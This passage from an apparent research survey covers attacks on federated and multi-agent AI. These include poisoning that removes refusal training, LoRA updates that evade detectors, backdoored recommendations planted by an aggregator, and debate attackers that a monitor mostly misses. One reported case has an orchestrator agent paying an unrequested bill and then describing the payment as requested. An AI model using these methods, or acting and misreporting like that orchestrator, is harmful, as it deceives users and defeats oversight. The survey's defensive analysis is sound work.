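The defence reduced token use only slightly against false errors, partly because the attack was weak. An undisturbed agent used 179,400 tokens, and even four errors raised that by only about a fifth. Against repeated padding, the defended agent used fewer tokens but completed 43% of tasks, compared with 57% for the unprotected agent.

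Much of the protection came from the recovery pool. Averaged over all strengths of each attack, agents completed between 21% and 31% of tasks without the pool and between 55% and 64% with it. They completed 76% when there was no attack, so an attacker can still make some tasks fail but can no longer run up an unlimited bill.

Chen and colleagues also did not adapt their attacks to the defence. An attacker who knew roughly how large the budgets were could keep the added work within them. The design is best suited to routine business processes, where the subtasks can be specified in advance and a program can check the results. It would be harder to use for open-ended programming, which SkillBloat targets, and the researchers did not test it there.

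### Making a shared model unsafe

Budgets limit what a running agent can waste, but they do nothing about a fault that participants train into a shared model.

Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, showed how a few participants could remove a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. In their simulation, ten participants fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to follow instructions over 100 rounds. Seven trained on ordinary conversations. The other three trained on harmful requests paired with helpful answers, which attackers could take from public safety datasets or generate with another language model. In each round, the aggregator picked three participants and averaged their updates.

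The table shows the percentage of answers to harmful requests that an automated judge rated safe. In these runs, a language model wrote the attackers' data.

| Honest participants' data | No attack | Attack | Attack with the best of six existing defences | Attack followed by repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat | 66.2% | 11.4% | 16.7% | 83.1% |
| WildChat | 43.3% | 5.8% | 10.2% | 72.5% |

With LMSYS-Chat, the model scored 4.19 on a test of general helpfulness both with and without the attack, so participants who tested only its performance on ordinary tasks would not have noticed the attack. The attack also worked about as well with 50 or 100 participants when 30% of them were malicious.

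Five of the six defences look for updates that differ from the rest, or use a form of averaging that gives extreme values less influence. The sixth, FoolsGold, looks for participants whose updates are suspiciously alike. All six failed because the malicious updates did not stand out in either way. Honest participants teach the model to answer requests fully and directly. The attackers teach it to do the same for requests it should refuse, and both kinds of training change the weights in similar ways. When the researchers measured how similar the participants' updates were, the malicious ones did not form a separate group. One defence, Krum, gave no weight to two honest participants.

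The small number of updates in each round may have made the defences' job harder. If the aggregator chooses three of ten participants at random and three of the ten are malicious, at least two of the chosen three will be malicious with probability

(3 × 7 + 1) ÷ 120 = 18.3%

In about 18 of the 100 rounds, the attackers would be in the majority, and a method that relies on the majority would favour them.

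Repair worked much better than detection. After the last round, the aggregator fine-tuned the model on 1,000 examples, a mix of ordinary requests with helpful answers and harmful requests with refusals. The repaired models were safer than models that had never been attacked. However, participants had already received the unsafe model during training, and the repair protects only those who switch to the new version. The repair also depends on the aggregator knowing what kind of behaviour to restore, so it would be less useful against a hidden error about a subject missing from the 1,000 examples.

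### Hiding damage in LoRA updates

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Comes with Low Security*, exploit the way some federations check LoRA updates. A LoRA update changes the model only through the product of two matrices, A and B. The aggregator in these federations inspects and averages A and B separately, then multiplies the averages, so it never inspects the product of any participant's matrices.

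An example with single numbers in place of matrices shows the weakness. One honest participant sends 2 and 1, and another sends 1 and 2, so both products are 2. An attacker sends 2 and 2. Each of the attacker's numbers matches one that an honest participant sent in the same position, so neither looks odd, but their product is 4 instead of 2.

The attack, called gradient assembly poisoning, has two stages. The attacker first fine-tunes a private copy of the model to give wrong answers to selected questions, which produces target versions of the matrices A and B. Then, in each round of federated training, the attacker submits matrices that pull the averages towards this target. To avoid standing out, the attacker limits how much the submitted matrices change between rounds and how far they are from the other participants' average.

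Two of the ten participants in the experiments were malicious and worked independently. A check on the size of each matrix caught none of their updates. A method that looks for unusual patterns across updates also caught none, and it wrongly flagged 13.65% of honest updates. A third method, FoolsGold, caught 1.2% of the malicious updates.

The damage varied widely between models. It was worst for ChatGLM-6B, whose grammatical errors rose from 3.9 to 13.3 per answer. Its score on BLEU, which measures how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer, fell from 0.76 to 0.57. LLaMA-33B's BLEU score stayed at 0.81. The paper's text reports a fall from 0.83 to 0.71 for LLaMA-13B, but its detailed results show a rise from 0.77 to 0.83 for that model and a fall from 0.80 to 0.71 for LLaMA-7B.

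Dong and colleagues also counted answers with malicious content, which rose from 1.4% to 6.6% for LLaMA-7B and from 0.3% to 5.6% for ChatGLM-6B. In the same runs, the share of unusable answers fell from 6.9% to 2.9% for LLaMA-7B and from 6.9% to 1.7% for ChatGLM-6B, so an organisation that counted only unusable answers would have thought the model was improving.

The obvious remedy is to check the product as well. Dong and colleagues recommend this but did not test it, and they warn that it would give up some of LoRA's efficiency. The extra cost need not be large. For two matrices of rank 8, the aggregator can find the overall size of the product without calculating its millions of entries:

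size of BA = √ trace[(BᵀB)(AAᵀ)]

The symbol ᵀ means that a matrix's rows and columns are swapped, and the trace is the sum of the numbers on its main diagonal. Both BᵀB and AAᵀ are only 8 by 8. A similar shortcut gives the similarity between two participants' products. These checks could reveal an attacker whose matrices look normal only when viewed separately. They would probably be less effective against the attack on refusals, in which the malicious training itself resembled honest training.

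### Blind spots are poisoning

Neither attack on a shared model is prompt injection, because the model misbehaves in response to ordinary questions from its legitimate users.

The "tactical blindspots" in Lee and colleagues' disruption scenario belong with these attacks. The researchers attribute them to "carefully crafted prompts", but only poisoned training could give every ally the same blind spot.

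The results by subject in *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* are the closest thing to a measurement of such a blind spot. For LLaMA-7B, the share of corrupted answers about geography and engineering rose from 0.81% to 7.56%, more than for any other subject. The paper correctly reports this as an increase of 833%, but more than nine in ten answers on those subjects were still uncorrupted. An ally who asked a few test questions about bridges or terrain could easily miss the problem. To detect it, the ally would need to ask many questions on each subject and compare the results with those of an earlier model.

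## False information

A false-information attack makes a system give a wrong answer that the attacker has chosen, while the system otherwise runs normally. For example, a recruiter's system might deliver the shortlist for a forklift job on time but include an applicant who can't drive a forklift. No task fails and no bill goes up, so the usual signs of disruption are missing.

### How a false claim enters and spreads

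The applicant could hide an instruction in his CV for the database agent to record him as licensed. That would be indirect prompt injection, like the manipulated-content attacks in Lee and Tiwari's Prompt Infection. He could also lie and write that he has a licence. Training a model to treat outside text as information rather than instructions does not stop this, because the lie contains no instruction.

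Once the database agent accepts the claim that the applicant has a licence, it may pass the claim to the orchestrator without noting that it came from his CV.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MADBench*, recorded a similar process in a test of multi-agent debate, where several agents work on the same task, read one another's answers and revise their own before an orchestrator or a vote settles the result. Five agents running on GPT-4o had to update a customer's address from a file. The file contained a planted instruction to read a bill as well, with no mention of paying it. The bill was genuine and included a request for a payment of 98.70.

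At first, two of the five agents recommended paying. After one round of debate all five did, including one that had proposed changing only the address. The orchestrator sent the money and then described the payment as part of the user's request. A single agent that read the same two files changed the address and paid nothing. This is only one run, but it shows that a group can turn a hint into a false statement that the attacker never wrote.

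### Manipulated knowledge in a group of agents

In an early study, *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities*, Ju, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured how far one agent's false facts spread. Five agents talked in a shared chat room for three rounds. The attacker could not change any prompts, but altered one agent's weights before it joined. Extra training made this agent prefer long answers full of evidence, even invented evidence. A small edit to one layer then changed a single fact, such as the sport the baseball player Kenny Lofton plays.

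The table shows how often the other four agents gave the false answer after the chat, for two sets of 1,000 facts. It also shows how often agents gave the false answer later, when they had left the chat but could search a stored copy of it. The ranges cover different numbers of retrieved passages.

| Model | CounterFact, after chat | zsRE, after chat | CounterFact, from stored chat | zsRE, from stored chat |
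|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 42.3% | 43.3% | 27.0–40.5% | 18.5–31.5% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 38.4% | 22.2% | 36.9–40.4% | 22.9–26.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 50.9% | 40.3% | 38.5–50.7% | 25.4–27.7% |

The false facts persisted after the conversation, even without the altered agent. Offensive or harmful claims spread less, appearing in between 10% and 18% of answers after the conversation.

Vicuna repeated false facts from CounterFact 47.7% of the time when the researchers only stated them, and 87.1% of the time when they added evidence that Vicuna itself had made up. The group also influenced the altered Vicuna agent, which gave the planted CounterFact answers 98.6% of the time when questioned alone but 62.7% of the time after the group chat.

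These models were small, and many of the facts were obscure. Without an attack, the models answered between 13% and 51% of the questions correctly, depending on the model and the set. The results are therefore more informative about agents accepting an answer to something they don't know than about agents giving up a correct answer. The attack works through altered weights, and the altered agent has no instruction to spread anything, so it is not prompt injection.

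### Attacks on debate

In *MAD-SPEAR*, Cui and Du (2025) attacked debates between agents by injecting text into outside material that a few of the agents read, such as a web page or a CV. An agent that follows the text ignores the other agents' answers and writes several messages instead of one, each formatted as if it came from a different agent and all supporting the same wrong answer. The other agents then seem to be in the minority, and language models tend to conform to a majority.

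Cui and Du measure a debate's safety margin as

e = agents with the right answer − agents with a wrong answer

If one of six agents is compromised, the honest agents outnumber it five to one. If the compromised agent invents five more voices, the honest agents appear to be outnumbered six to five. Cui and Du report that the attack still had a strong effect when only one agent in six was compromised. A program that counts one vote per agent would not count the invented voices, but they could still persuade real agents to change their votes.

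Liu and colleagues gave the attacker full control of one to three of the five GPT-4o agents. The table shows how often this turned a correct final answer into a wrong one.

| Compromised agents | All argue for the same wrong answer | Each picks its own wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 14.8% | 7.5% |
| 2 of 5 | 17.0% | 11.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 28.3% | 11.3% |

Even when most agents were compromised, the orchestrator usually rejected their answer, because it weighed the agents' evidence rather than just counting votes. At most 3.26% of the honest agents that began with the right answer gave in and switched to a wrong one.

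The attack could succeed without persuading the honest agents. In one run, the agents debated which film had earned the most worldwide. Three compromised agents answered *Avengers: Endgame*. The two honest agents first answered *Avatar*, but after the debate they said only that the evidence was unclear. The orchestrator chose *Avengers: Endgame* because most agents agreed on it. When the attacker controlled the orchestrator, every attack succeeded.

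With three compromised agents arguing for the same answer, the success rate fell to 6.9% for GPT-5 and 3.3% for GPT-6 Astra. The improvement is too large to be chance, but its exact size is uncertain because the counts inferred from the percentages are small, 15 of 53 cases for GPT-4o and 2 of 61 for GPT-6 Astra.

In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) got very different results with a single attacker in a group of four. They first used about 3,000 recorded debates to train a small model to imitate the honest agents. They then trained the attacker against this imitation model until it learned which arguments worked. During a real debate, the attacker drafted several messages and sent the one that the imitation model predicted would work best.

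The three honest agents, which ran on Qwen3.5-9B, answered 68.9% of difficult multiple-choice questions correctly without an attacker and 25.4% with the trained attacker. Replacing the attacker with an untrained model reduced their accuracy only to 61.0%, so most of the damage came from the training and planning. The trained attacker invented derivations, made confident assertions and claimed that the group had already agreed. MAD-SPEAR also fakes agreement, but does so by simulating additional agents.

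A language model that monitored the debates identified the attacker in 13.0% of them. It also accused some agent in 20.5% of debates that had no attacker, so its accusations were weak evidence. In 68.5% of the attacked debates, the honest majority chose the attacker's answer and the monitor failed to identify the attacker.

The weaker persuasion in *MADBench* may therefore reflect weaker arguments as well as stronger models. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that more carefully designed proposals might persuade more of the honest agents. Neither test of controlled agents involves prompt injection, since the attacker is already a member of the group and argues for an answer. An outsider would first have to take over an agent, for example through planted text, and then make it argue as well as the trained attacker did.

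Three existing defences that filter or weigh messages raised accuracy under the trained attack to only between 32.3% and 46.1%. Ju, Sun and colleagues instead trained the honest agents on recorded attacks to keep the answers they would have given without an attacker. Accuracy was then 68.8% under attack and 71.3% without one. However, they did not retrain the attacker against these agents, as a determined opponent would.

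### Herding without an attacker

Agents can also mislead one another when nobody is trying to deceive them. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (October 2026), Hashemi, Ji and colleagues adapted Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs and some could see how often others had downloaded each one. Their version used 13 language models and 48 newly generated songs. Each agent saw the titles, chose four songs, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend.

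For each model, the researchers ran 17 separate populations. In one, agents chose independently. In eight others, they saw how many recommendations each song had received so far. In the remaining eight, the list was also in order of popularity. The researchers measured how far visible counts moved a population's choices by

D = Σ p × log(p ÷ q)

where p is a song's share of recommendations when agents see the counts, q is its share when they choose independently, and Σ means adding up over all the songs. If two songs would each get half the recommendations independently but split them 80 to 20 when counts are visible, D is about 0.19. If the counts change nothing, it is 0.

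On average, D was about nine times as high for the models as for the people in Music Lab when the counts were visible, and about four times as high when the list was also sorted by popularity. For all 13 models, the first 30 agents' choices from sorted lists predicted a song's later popularity better than the song's appeal to independent agents did. More capable models generally followed the crowd less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level with sorted lists.

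Human groups tended to recover, with later choices matching the songs' independent appeal better than earlier ones in 15 of the 16 populations that could see download counts. The models showed no consistent recovery, and with ordered lists the average change was close to zero. The comparison is rough because people listened to music and the models read lyrics. The models might have recovered in a longer experiment.

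This is good evidence that a small early lead can grow on its own. An attacker who faked the first few recommendations might therefore gain a lasting advantage with little effort, but Hashemi and colleagues did not test that. Their agents received no planted text, so the results do not show how often a model follows an injected instruction. The agents also had no correct answer to abandon, and choosing a popular song is not a mistake in the way that naming the wrong film is.

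### Planting answers in a jointly trained model

In federated learning, the aggregator is in a good position to plant a chosen answer, even though it never sees the training data. Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Aggregator Cheats*, showed this for models that answer medical, mental-health and legal questions. Their attack makes a model recommend a particular business, such as a clinic, when the user asks for a recommendation:

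1. During training, the aggregator examines some of the participants' updates to find out which words their data contained. An update to part of the model is built largely from the embeddings of the words in the training text, so the aggregator looks for words whose embeddings fit the update closely.
2. It gives those words to another language model, which writes realistic questions and answers. Each comes in a normal version and in one where the user also asks for a recommendation and the answer includes the attacker's business.
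3. After the last round, it fine-tunes the finished model on both versions and sends the result to the participants.

In the attack by Shi and colleagues described earlier, the aggregator tried to reconstruct whole texts. Here the aggregator needs only enough typical words to imitate the participants' data.

The table shows results for models in which the participants trained all the weights. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 10.

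| Model and subject | Answers with the planted recommendation, when asked for one | Score on normal questions, no attack | Score on normal questions, after attack | Score when asked for a recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, medical | 95% | 7.69 | 7.41 | 6.02 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, mental health | 100% | 8.44 | 8.49 | 8.16 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, legal | 100% | 7.61 | 7.81 | 7.82 |
| Qwen3-8B, medical | 100% | 7.32 | 7.30 | 5.68 |
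| Qwen3-8B, mental health | 75% | 8.27 | 8.61 | 8.16 |
| Qwen3-8B, legal | 78% | 7.40 | 7.39 | 6.87 |

A participant who tested the model on normal questions would notice almost nothing, and some scores rose. Zhu and colleagues suggest this is because the outside model writes fluent, well-organised text. The medical answers that contained a recommendation scored lower, partly because the scoring counts promotion as bias.

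The words recovered from the updates were essential for hiding the attack. In a preliminary test on medical questions, fine-tuning the model on entirely invented examples made the recommendation appear 93% of the time, but the score on normal questions fell from 7.69 to 4.67. With a public medical dataset, it appeared only 32% of the time and the score fell to 5.75.

Unlike the dishonest aggregator, a participant that poisons its own data already has real examples and doesn't need to reconstruct any. But averaging dilutes its update, and honest updates in later rounds weaken the effect further. Several attackers together can overcome this, as when three in ten participants removed a model's safety training. The aggregator avoids the problem by acting last, when no other update can dilute its change.

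The planted answer fades if a participant keeps training. In a medical test, it appeared 95% of the time at first, 42% after 40 further steps on the participant's own data and 8% after 100 steps of five examples each. Participants could also check for the attack by comparing the final change to the model with earlier ones. The final change was 2.9 times the usual size for one medical dataset and 2.4 times for the mental-health data, although an attacker who expected this check could make a smaller change. With secure aggregation, which hides individual updates, the recommendation still appeared in 98% to 100% of cases.

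This attack is a backdoor, not prompt injection. It deceives users into taking an advertisement for medical advice, although the paid recommendation is not necessarily false, since the clinic may be good. The same method could presumably plant a false fact about a drug, but Zhu and colleagues tested only recommendations.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

Suppose three agents each get 20% of questions wrong. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong together on

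0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%

of questions. If they always make the same errors, the figure is 20%. Agreement is therefore only as reassuring as the agents' errors are independent.

The 2026 paper *Smart Alone, Blind Together* measured how often copies of one model fail together at Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players have to reason about what their teammates know. Three copies failed together far more often than they would if their errors were independent. Most of the excess arises because some situations are hard for every copy, which alone would make joint errors 3.8 to 11.2 times as common as under independence. Some models made more joint errors than this shared difficulty could explain. Claude Opus 5.5 made 1.66 times as many, while GPT-5.4-mini showed no such excess. Using different models removes this additional excess but not the shared difficulty.

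Agreement among different models can still be good evidence when nobody interferes. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families were unanimously wrong on 6 of 198 difficult science questions and none of 530 mathematics problems. Only four of the six turned out to be real shared errors, and in each the models relied on the same mistaken convention or assumption.

An attacker can remove this independence by showing every agent the same misleading material. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) tested agents that read a shared feed. They accepted a rumour more than half the time, whether the group decided by majority vote or a judge with access to the original material reviewed the answers. The evidence itself can be true. The error lies in how agents connect the pieces, so checking each piece separately would not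 reveal it.

Discussion can also create agreement without adding knowledge. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, gave agents the initial answers of people who had discussed a logic puzzle in groups. In two follow-up analyses designed to make the comparison fairer, the agents' rate of full agreement was 34 to 44 percentage points higher than the people's, and their agreement did not track accuracy.

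*Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) argues more generally that if all the agents' answers depend on the same internal representation of a question, no statistic calculated from those answers can distinguish a correct consensus from a wrong one. Adding more such agents doesn't help, so a judgement from outside the group is needed. The argument assumes that the agents share everything relevant, which is closer to the truth for copies of one model than for a group of different models.

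### Source records and independent checks

The study of rumours suggests that agents that pass on summaries should record the evidence for each conclusion and any connections an agent added. A later agent could then see that five reports depend on one web page. If the page turned out to be false, the owner could find every conclusion that relied on it. The recruiter's shortlist would read "forklift licence, according to the applicant's CV" rather than just "forklift licence".

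Liu and colleagues' debates included a simple form of this, requiring each agent to attach its full search results to its answer. In one test, the researchers planted documents in three of the five agents' databases that named John Clarke as the winner of a Nobel Prize that John Clauser had won. The two agents with clean databases found the right name. They were outnumbered, but the orchestrator compared the evidence and chose Clauser. A single agent with the planted documents answered Clarke and described them as several independent sources.

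Across the factual questions, this kind of poisoning succeeded against a group of five agents at 74% of the rate against a single agent. The clean databases and the comparison of evidence helped, but most attacks that worked on one agent still worked on the group. In office tasks where every agent read the same altered file, attacks aimed at the answer succeeded at 105% of the single-agent rate. This fits the idea that the clean sources provided the protection, although the tasks also differed.

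The agents wrote these records themselves, and a compromised agent can invent a search result as easily as an answer. It would be safer for an ordinary program to log each search and attach the result. That would prove where a claim came from but not that it is true, because the log would be accurate even if the applicant's CV falsely said that he has a licence.

Checking whether a claim is true requires a source that the attacker doesn't control. A recruiter would learn more about a claimed forklift licence by asking the body that issues it than by having any number of agents reread the CV. In a military alliance, there may be no such source. If only one ally has recordings of a certain radar, the others can't check its claims against anything else, and a record of sources would only show that they are relying on that ally alone.

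## How the attacks change with the form of federation

The damage one dishonest member can do depends on how many members there are and what they exchange. In joint training, averaging dilutes each member's contribution. When members share documents or messages instead, a single planted sentence can reach the model intact.

### A few organisations or very many devices

In cross-silo training, the participants are organisations, usually between 2 and 100 of them (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019, *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*). The aggregator knows who each one is, and all of them can take part in every round. Each participant sees its own data and each new version of the shared model, sends one update per round, and can query its copy of the model as often as it likes. The aggregator sees every update, unless the participants hide them, and decides which model everyone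 receives.

In cross-device training, the participants are phones or other personal devices, and there may be billions. The aggregator typically picks 50 to 5,000 for a round, and at least 5% of those will probably drop out, for example because a battery runs low. A device will probably take part only once, if at all. It receives the model for that round, sends one update, and may later get the finished model as part of an app. Google trains models for its Gboard phone keyboard this way.

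Among five organisations that count equally, each supplies 1/5 of the average in every round. In a round with 1,000 devices, each supplies 1/1,000. If the aggregator draws those devices at random from 10 million, a given device has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being in any one round. Its average share over the whole of training is therefore

1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000

After 1,000 rounds, only about one device in ten has taken part. An attacker would need to control about 2 million of the 10 million devices to have the same weight as one of the five organisations.

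An attacker with a small weight in the average can try to compensate by sending a huge update. To raise one model parameter by 0.10 in a round, it would have to send +0.50 as one of five organisations but +100 as one of 1,000 devices. Norm bounding blocks the +100 update because the aggregator shrinks any update above a certain size to that size. A limit loose enough for honest updates might still let +0.50 through. An organisation can also repeat its attack every round, while later updates from other devices gradually weaken the effect of a device's update.

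*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) measured how much compromised devices could lower the overall accuracy of small classifiers of images and purchases. With plain averaging, 0.1% of devices training on mislabelled data lowered accuracy on handwritten characters from 83.4% to 81.4%. When the attackers altered their updates directly, 0.01% of devices lowered it to 73.4%. With more robust averaging rules, even 1% of devices lowered accuracy by less than 1% in most settings.

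The researchers call plain averaging highly robust, which overstates its robustness, given the ten-point loss. But for an app with a billion installations, 0.01% is 100,000 phones, so a lone poisoner would do almost no harm.

A large federation gives no such protection against someone who queries the finished model. The attacker in Hu and colleagues' court experiment sent only normal updates, so its weight in the average made no difference. In a cross-device federation, anyone who can extract the model from the app could try the same attack. The model may have memorised less from a phone that took part in only one round, but far more people would be able to query it.

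### Adding up updates without seeing them

An update can reveal data even without an elaborate attack. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a keyboard model with at least one weight for each word in its vocabulary. That weight changes only if the user typed the word, so the non-zero entries in a phone's update show which words its owner has typed recently.

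The aggregator needs only the sum of the updates, and secure aggregation lets it calculate the sum without seeing any of them. Suppose three participants, A, B and C, want to change a weight by +0.06, −0.03 and +0.12, as in the earlier example of averaging:

1. They write the updates as whole hundredths: 6, −3 and 12. They agree to count in a circle from 0 to 99, so that 100 becomes 0 and −1 becomes 99.
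2. Each pair secretly agrees on a random number from 0 to 99, called a mask. A and B pick 40, A and C pick 75, and B and C pick 20.
3. In each pair, one participant adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it.
4. Each participant sends the result to the aggregator, which adds up the three numbers.

| Participant | Update | Masks | Calculation | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | +40, +75 | 121 | 21 |
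| B | −3 | −40, +20 | −23 | 77 |
| C | 12 | −75, −20 | −83 | 17 |
| Sum | 15 | 0 | 15 | 115, which becomes 15 |

Each mask is added once and subtracted once, so the masks cancel. The aggregator divides 15 by three and raises the weight by 0.05, as it would without masks. It learns nothing about the updates beyond their total, because with random masks A was equally likely to send any number from 0 to 99, whatever its update.

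If C loses its connection before sending, the masks it shared with A and B remain in the sum. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore have participants split their secrets into encrypted pieces and distribute them in advance, so that a large enough group can help the aggregator remove a missing participant's masks. But a dishonest aggregator could pretend that C had dropped out, collect C's masks and subtract them from the 17 it had actually received. To prevent this, each participant adds a second, private mask, and the others will help remove either its shared masks or its private one, but never both.

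The protocol still works if up to a third of the participants drop out. With 1,024 participants and about a million numbers in each update, they send 1.73 times as much data as they would without protection.

The protection is weaker in a small group. If the sum reveals that some member's data contained a certain word, a federation of five has only five members it could have come from. An aggregator that colluded with four of them could subtract their updates from the sum and read the fifth.

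### Masks hide attackers too

Suppose B is a free-rider and its update is 0. After masking, it sends 80 instead of 77. If B is a poisoner trying to raise the weight by 0.30, it sends 10. Neither number looks more unusual to the aggregator than 77. The total changes from 15 to 18 with the free-rider or 48 with the poisoner, but the aggregator cannot determine what the total should have been or who changed it.

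S2-WEF and the other detectors that compare participants' updates can't work as designed when those updates are hidden. Lin and colleagues anticipated this for free-riders in 2019, and *SAFELearning* (2021) notes that hidden updates let a poisoner submit any values. Researchers have proposed several compromises.

One way to find an attacker without seeing individual models is to reveal only the combined models of small groups. *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) divided 15 participants into eight overlapping groups of four. The aggregator tests each group's combined model on 100 images of its own. If a group does badly, and three of its members also belong to groups that do well, the fourth member is the likely attacker. The actual method makes this inference statistically, because the tests are sometimes wrong.

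In one experiment, five of the 15 participants labelled horses as deer. Without a defence, the shared model mistook 38.4% of horses for deer. The more aggressive version of the method reduced this to 5.3%, but also lowered the model's overall accuracy from 78.1% to 76.5%. The round with the group tests took about twice as much communication as a normal round and hid each participant's update among only four instead of 15.

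The method did worse when participants had very different data. On images of skin disease, with five attackers labelling melanoma as harmless moles, it cut the attack's success from 38.7% to 17.7%. It also lowered the model's accuracy from 60.3% to 54.9%, because it excluded honest participants with unusual data. The method would probably miss a free-rider, since returning the shared model hardly affects a group's accuracy. In a federation of five, it would also reveal too much, because an aggregator that knew the sum of all five updates and the sum of four of them from the same round could subtract to find the fifth.

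Participants can also use zero-knowledge proofs to show that their updates are not too large, without revealing the updates themselves. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) combines such proofs with secure aggregation, so that the aggregator can leave out any participant whose proof fails and still get the sum of the remaining updates. Each participant needs 1.1 seconds of computation and sends 166 kilobytes for an update of about 1,000 numbers, or 15 seconds and 660 kilobytes for about 16,000 numbers.

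Ma and colleagues consider large language models out of scope. The LoRA update in the earlier example covers only one matrix, but it has four times as many numbers as the largest update they tested, and a language model has many such matrices. Two earlier systems ran out of memory on the largest updates in the cost comparison in *Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2023).

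Limiting the size of updates is most useful in large federations. Ma and colleagues cite a backdoor experiment in which attackers enlarged their updates, and a limit that 90% of honest updates met stopped them almost completely. In a federation of five organisations, a poisoner can stay within the limit and still supply a fifth of the updates. A free-rider's update of zero always passes because it is the smallest possible.

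The aggregator could instead judge only the combined model. In *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025), participants test each new model on their own data and report the results. The aggregator then adjusts the reputations of those who trained in the previous round and chooses the participants with the best reputations for the next one. This is compatible with secure aggregation because nobody inspects individual updates. It seems better suited to federations in which different participants train in different rounds, because if the same five organisations train every time, a bad result lowers all their reputations equally. A dishonest participant could also lie about its test results.

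These methods mostly assume that the aggregator follows the rules, though it may try to learn private information from the updates. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the aggregator sees every update but doesn't have to be trusted to follow the rules. It leaves out updates that point in an unusual direction and publishes a proof that it filtered and averaged correctly, which the other participants can check without seeing the updates. In tests with several poisoning attacks, accuracy fell by less than 4% on average, and creating and checking the proofs took minutes.

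Proving the average should expose an aggregator that plants an advertisement in the finished model after the last round, because the altered model would no longer match the proven average. Lesaignoux and colleagues deliberately do not try to hide updates from the aggregator. Robust averaging relies on sorting and comparing numbers, and comparing hidden numbers is slow because stopping the calculation early could reveal information about them.

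A federation therefore has to decide what it trusts the aggregator to do. If participants trust the aggregator to calculate honestly but don't trust it with their updates, they can use a system like Armadillo, at least for small models. A system like the one by Lesaignoux and colleagues suits participants who are willing to let the aggregator see their updates but don't trust its calculations.

### Training without a central server

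Participants can also train together without an aggregator. Each sends its model to a few others, its neighbours, and averages the models it receives with its own. If every participant has four neighbours, each supplies 1/5 of every neighbour's average, even in a network of thousands. Its influence on distant participants is smaller and takes longer to arrive. Each neighbour also sees the participant's model directly, so several parties could try to reconstruct its data.

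Poisoning is harder to detect because nobody sees all the updates. *PoCQ* (2026) points out that the standard robust averaging rules require one party to see every update in a round, and that some also require knowing the number of attackers. A dishonest participant could send different models to different neighbours, who would notice only if they compared the models they received.

A shared ledger can take over some of an aggregator's checks. In *ZK-HybridFL* (2026), participants hold a stake and lose part of it if their updates fail. In one simulation, five faulty participants submitted 500 updates designed to look legitimate. Two extra proofs caught 481 of them and added at most 23 milliseconds per update. The faulty participants' share of the total stake fell from about 50% to 15%. A separate test measured the effect of "lazy" participants who don't send updates and so look much like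 free-riders.

### Retrieval over several owners' documents

Organisations can share knowledge without training a model. Each organisation keeps its own collection of documents. When a user asks a question, the host that runs the language model searches all the collections and adds the best passages to the model's input. A member organisation can ask questions, read the answers and supply documents. The host sees every question and every passage that the organisations release, and could alter either.

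When members share documents, nothing dilutes a dishonest member's contribution. If five members supply two passages each, one member controls only two of the ten, but the model reads the passages as text and does not average them, so a single passage containing an instruction can determine the whole answer. This is ordinary indirect prompt injection, so Lee and colleagues' label fits members who share documents better than members who share updates. A passage that contains false information but no instruction may also work.

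Leakage is in one respect easier to control than in a jointly trained model, because an owner can refuse a request or withdraw a document, whereas it can't remove what a model has memorised from copies that others already hold. Questions can leak information too. An ally that suddenly asks about the depth of a particular harbour reveals something about its plans to the host, and perhaps to the owners of the documents. Free-riding is easier to spot because the host can count the useful passages each owner supplies, although a member could pad its collection with worthless files.

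*CONTROLNET* (Yao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studies a similar system with one server, users who have different access rights, and a collector who fills the database. Dishonest users try to reach documents they aren't allowed to see, and a dishonest collector plants documents that are false or that hijack conversations. The paper's firewall examines a model's internal activations for signs of a malicious query or document. For example, it blocks a doctor's query about the hospital's income. Its detection score was above 0.909, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means that it always rates a malicious case as more suspicious than a harmless one.

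That firewall depends on one server that has a record of everybody's role. With several owners, a hospital would have to either trust another hospital's statement that the person asking is a doctor or check this itself before releasing a passage.

### Agents of different organisations

A manufacturer's purchasing agent that orders from a supplier's sales agent sees the supplier's agent card and the sales agent's replies. It can send any text, including any request, but the supplier decides what the sales agent may reveal or do. There is no aggregator, and the nearest equivalent is the directory or platform that connects the agents. That directory or platform can decide which agents appear in a search and may be able to read or change their messages.

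Separate ownership limits some attacks. All the agents in OMNI-LEAK worked for the same office, whereas the supplier's agent normally has no right to use the manufacturer's database. A planted instruction would therefore have to get the manufacturer's own agent to hand over records. But separate ownership also makes cleanup harder, because a company can search its own agents' memory files for a planted rule but can only ask its suppliers to search theirs.

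Averaging doesn't help here either, and the manufacturer may have only one supplier for a part, so it has no second answer to compare. Most of the experiments on leaks, loops and false claims in groups of agents put all the agents under one owner. The hijacked agents on Moltbook and Lark are closer to the manufacturer's situation, because the attacker approached them from outside through a shared platform.

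### The evidence for each class

The table sorts the evidence discussed so far. "Measured" means an experiment tested the attack in that form of federation or a simulation of it. "Argued only" means the claim is based on reasoning or on results from a different arrangement.

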